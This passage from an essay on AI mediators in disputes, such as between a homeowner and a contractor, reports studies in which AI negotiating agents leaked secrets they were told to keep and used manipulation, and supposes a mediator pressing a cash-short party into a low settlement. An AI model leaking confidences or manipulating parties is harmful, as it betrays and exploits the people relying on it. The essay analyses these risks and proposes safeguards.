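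The homeowner and the contractor could also agree first on who pays what, and only then tell the mediator in confidence about his new job and her worry about the driver. This is harder for them than for a buyer and a seller because they have to agree while they are angry.

A mediator that hears confidences must keep them. Thirteen of the mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed meet each side alone, partly so that people can admit things they would not say in front of someone they distrust. AI systems may not be discreet enough for this. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations among AI agents that each held private information. Even when explicitly told to keep it secret, agents running on GPT-5 leaked 25% of it and those on Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 51%, mostly through hints. These were older models, and they were bargaining for one side, not mediating.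 But even a perfectly discreet mediator could reveal something through a proposal. If it suggests that the contractor finish by Sunday, the homeowner may guess that the contractor starts another job on Monday.

Knowing people's motives also makes it easier to manipulate them. A mediator that knows the contractor is short of money could get a quick settlement by pressing him to accept too little, and the settlement would count as a success. Juneja and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro used manipulation in 38% of the cases in the simulated negotiations. An AI can also influence the parties unintentionally. One of the professional mediators described a case where an AI suggested a settlement figure and the parties became so fixed on it that the talks stalled.

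Parties can also exploit the mediator. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined a system that charts each side's position and suggests a compromise. If a lawyer made an absurd demand to wreck the talks, a system that could not detect bad faith would chart it as a genuine need. They also imagined an AI that screens couples for domestic violence, and warned that it might misjudge a calm abuser and a distressed, incoherent victim. They did not build or test either system, but a mediator that infers motives could plausibly make both mistakes.

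If the mediator guesses at a person's motive, it should ask that person whether the guess is right, and never share it with the other side without their permission. It should not use the guess to decide whom to press harder. Either party should be able to reject a proposal or leave without giving a reason. Both should also know who is paying for the mediator, since a company that hires it for all its customer complaints may prefer cheap settlements to fair ones.

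If mediation fails and the dispute goes to an AI arbiter, the arbiter should be a separate system with no access to the mediator's conversations or guesses. Otherwise the contractor could admit to the mediator that he knew the homeowner was only angry, and later find his words quoted in the award.
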